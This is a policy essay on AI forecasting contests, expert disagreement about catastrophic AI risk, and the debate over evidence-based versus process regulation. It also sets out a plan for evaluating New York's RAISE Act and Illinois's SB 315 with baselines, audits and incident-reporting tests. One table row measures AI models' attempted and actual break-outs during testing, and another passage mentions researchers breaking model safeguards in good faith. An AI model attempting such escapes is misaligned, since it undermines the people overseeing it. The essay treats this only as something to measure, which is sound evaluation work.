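Forecasts are now good on questions whose answers can later be checked, and AI systems make them about as well as people. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, a contest open to both. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a separate comparison on questions from May to August, in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

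These contests reward people and programs for correctly predicting whether events will happen soon. Doing well in them is weak evidence of skill at judging rare disasters or what would have happened if a law had not passed. Experts disagree greatly on those questions.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' about 2%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

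If the experts are right, a law that halves the risk prevents six times as much expected harm as it would if the superforecasters were right. Averaging the two groups' estimates would hide this difference, so an official should work out whether the law is worth its cost under each estimate.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* suggests that watching AI improve may not settle such disagreements, because its experts differed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive. Assuming rapid progress, they predicted that the share of American adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of the fall to AI. Even once the 2050 participation rate is known, AI's contribution to any fall will still have to be estimated.

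The wording of a survey question can also mislead the people who report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, described in *Introducing LEAP*. For one question, panellists predicted how the panel itself would later judge events, and the institute first reported their answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. It corrected the report after readers objected. A later wave of the survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered the chance of an AI catastrophe and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. To learn what the panel thinks such a restriction would achieve, the institute would have to ask directly, because an expert may expect both events as a result of the same growing danger.

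### Should governments wait for proof?

With estimates this far apart, some people want better evidence before governments regulate. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of the mass-casualty harms the bill addressed. The investor Martin Casado wanted proof of marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

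An article in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, replies that if a policy is supposed to prevent a disaster, ideally there will never be evidence that the disaster can happen.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell develop this reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies disclose what suits them, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a safe record so far is weak evidence about unprecedented accidents. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more proof to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 researchers who signed a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies.

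The history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it does not show that the request is wrong. Some AI harms may be smaller than people fear, and a ban based on a mistaken fear also does harm.

The more useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument separates two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation limits how they go about it, as a duty to print nutrition facts does. Ignorance can justify delaying a substantive rule, they argue, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because process rules produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including

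- registering the most advanced systems with the government;
- risk assessments by the developer and by independent outsiders;
- reports on security, computing power and how people use a model after release;
- incident reports and protection for whistleblowers;
- a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the US federal government only one, a research institute.

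The other side's position is closer to this than the argument suggests. In 2025, Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 call, and a larger group of researchers proposed that governments encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices to the public, and monitor harms afterwards. They would also protect outside researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith, because companies' terms of service often forbid this. They still differ from Casper and colleagues in emphasis. They would choose interventions based on the evidence for each one, and would strengthen defences that help with or without AI, such as ordinary computer security.

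If-then commitments are a compromise between acting and waiting. A government or company says in advance that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. The newsletter's author likes them because people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Their weakness is that people can disagree about whether the condition has been met, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

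Casper and colleagues seem right about process rules, although they are too quick to call the downsides negligible. They note that lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down, and a badly designed reporting duty could make engineers even more reluctant to do so. Documents are also evidence of a law's effect only if an evaluator knows what companies were doing before the law. Evaluators should record that now for two American laws.

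### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most duties in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, start on the same day or a year later. Both acts closely follow California's SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue.

New York's law was tougher before it was amended. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and replaced a test based on computing power with the revenue threshold. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) describe the convergence of the New York and California laws as overwhelming.

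Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a safety framework | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | From January 2028 |
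| Statement filed with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year, from January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The audits are the main new feature. Each large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Latham & Watkins also expects few firms to have both auditing experience and knowledge of AI safety.

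### A plan to write before 1 January

Before the law takes effect, an evaluator should copy its aims into the evaluation plan, so that the law isn't later judged against different ones. New York's legislature stated two aims in its findings: to get timely and accurate information to the government and the public, and to have developers take care in proportion to the risk. The plan should score these separately, because the law could easily achieve the first without the second.

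Each case in the evaluation is one developer. Illinois must publish a list of the large developers that file statements, which gives evaluators an official set of cases that neither they nor the companies' critics chose. Evaluators should add smaller developers of frontier models and keep any company that later merges, leaves the state or falls below the revenue threshold. They should also add a separate entry for New York's original, stricter bill, because companies may have prepared for it.

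**Links and baselines.** Suppose Illinois's list has eight names. The evaluator could set these tests, to be scored in mid-2029 on evidence up to the end of 2028.

| Link | Measure | Baseline | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Developers that publish every required document | Documents published under SB 53 | Fewer than seven of eight |
| Information | Time from discovering an incident to reporting it | Reports to California in 2026 | Median above 72 hours |
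| Behaviour | Developers with a safety change that records or timing tie to the laws | Dated list of each developer's practices | Fewer than three of eight |
| Hazard | Attempted and actual break-outs per 100,000 comparable test runs | Tests of models in use in December 2026 | No fall, after adjusting for better detection |

The plan has no row for catastrophes, because two years without one would be almost no evidence either way.

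The evaluation needs more than one baseline because SB 53 has been in force for a year and developers have known about New York's law even longer, so some changes made in anticipation are already part of how they work. The evaluator should use archived web pages to reconstruct each company's practices in May 2025, before either legislature had passed its bill, and in December 2025. Comparing practices in 2028 with those in May 2025 covers the combined effect of the state laws, while comparing them with those in December 2026 covers only what New York and Illinois added after that date.

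Two people should score every framework independently, with the dates removed and the versions in random order, so that they cannot tell which came after the law. A language model could be a third scorer. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues score AI policies against written rubrics and compare several models at the task. Their instrument measures what a policy emphasises, not whether it works. They warn that the scores commercial models give vary with the prompt and the model, so an evaluator should fix the prompt in advance and avoid using a developer's model to grade that developer.

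Before January, forecasters should predict the result in every row, which can show whether a test is too easy. New York's own findings describe published frameworks as an established industry practice, so forecasters would probably give the compliance test a 95% chance of success even if New York had passed no law. Success would then be almost no evidence that the law had an effect, and the evaluator should replace the test with a harder one while there is time. Forecasters can also estimate what each result would have been without the laws. Nobody can score those estimates, but it is reasonable to give more weight to forecasters who did well on the predictions that can be checked.

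### Would the plan detect a law that works?

The behaviour test depends on only eight companies. Suppose that even if the laws change nothing, there is a 10% chance for each company that coders will wrongly credit them with a change. Treat the companies as independent. The chance that at least three of eight pass is then

- about 4% if the laws change nothing;
- about 32% if coders credit the laws at a quarter of companies on average;
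- about 86% if they credit the laws at half of companies on average.

A law with no effect would rarely pass the test, but a law that changed a quarter of companies would fail it about two times in three. The evaluator should therefore describe a failure as "no sign of a large effect" and publish these error rates with it. Developers also copy one another, so eight companies probably provide less information than the calculation assumes.

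The plan also lacks the unaffected comparison group that a difference-in-differences study needs. Every large developer that does business in the three states falls under all three laws, and a company that writes a framework for California will publish the same one in New York. Three features of the laws still allow some comparisons.

The staggered dates are of little use for evaluating the framework duty, because California's law already covered it in 2026. They are more useful for evaluating the audits, which are new in 2028. An evaluator could list ten practices that auditors will examine, such as naming an executive responsible for the framework, and ten equally easy ones that no state law mentions. Suppose that between 2027 and 2028 the share of companies following the first ten rises from 40% to 70%, and the share following the other ten rises from 40% to 55%. The evaluator would then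 attribute 15 percentage points of the increase to the audits instead of 30. This method subtracts any general rise in caution, but it overstates the audits' effect if companies neglect the unlisted practices to prepare for the auditor. The Act also doesn't specify a month for the audit, so if the eight companies agreed to draw lots for the order, an evaluator could compare the first four audited with the four still waiting, although those four would already be preparing.

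Comparing incident reports from developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold could show what effect the threat of a fine has, since the companies should otherwise be similar. Both groups must publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but only the larger companies can be fined for failing to do so. Few smaller companies will be available for comparison, however, because training a model of this size is so expensive. Developers that grow past the threshold are a better source, since each can be compared with itself a year earlier. But a company whose revenue has just doubled would probably have hired more safety staff even without the threat of a fine.

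The reporting deadlines offer the clearest test, although the effect being tested is modest. If companies took about two weeks to report incidents to California in 2026 and two or three days in 2027, New York's and Illinois's shorter deadline is the likely reason, because little else would cut reporting times to just under 72 hours. With four reports in each year, the chance that all four later reports would be faster than all four earlier ones by luck is one in 70. However, the definition of an incident is so narrow that there may be no reports at all. Any reports made to New York and Illinois are exempt from public records requests, and the yearly summaries from those states will contain only anonymised totals. Officials in all three states could fix this by publishing the number of hours each report took, without naming the company. Faster reports would satisfy New York's first aim, but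 would help with the second only if officials used the extra days to stop something.

The federal government may cut short a study of the New York and California laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the laws possible prime targets for a federal challenge, and President Trump wants Congress to override state laws on AI development. Evaluators should plan for this, because researchers can also measure what changes when a law stops applying. If a court suspended the laws in 2028 and companies stopped their audits and quarterly risk summaries within months, that would be good evidence that the laws had been sustaining those practices. If the companies continued, the laws could have made no difference, or they could have created habits that no longer needed enforcement. Asking the companies' safety staff in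 advance which practices they would drop without the laws would help distinguish between these two explanations.
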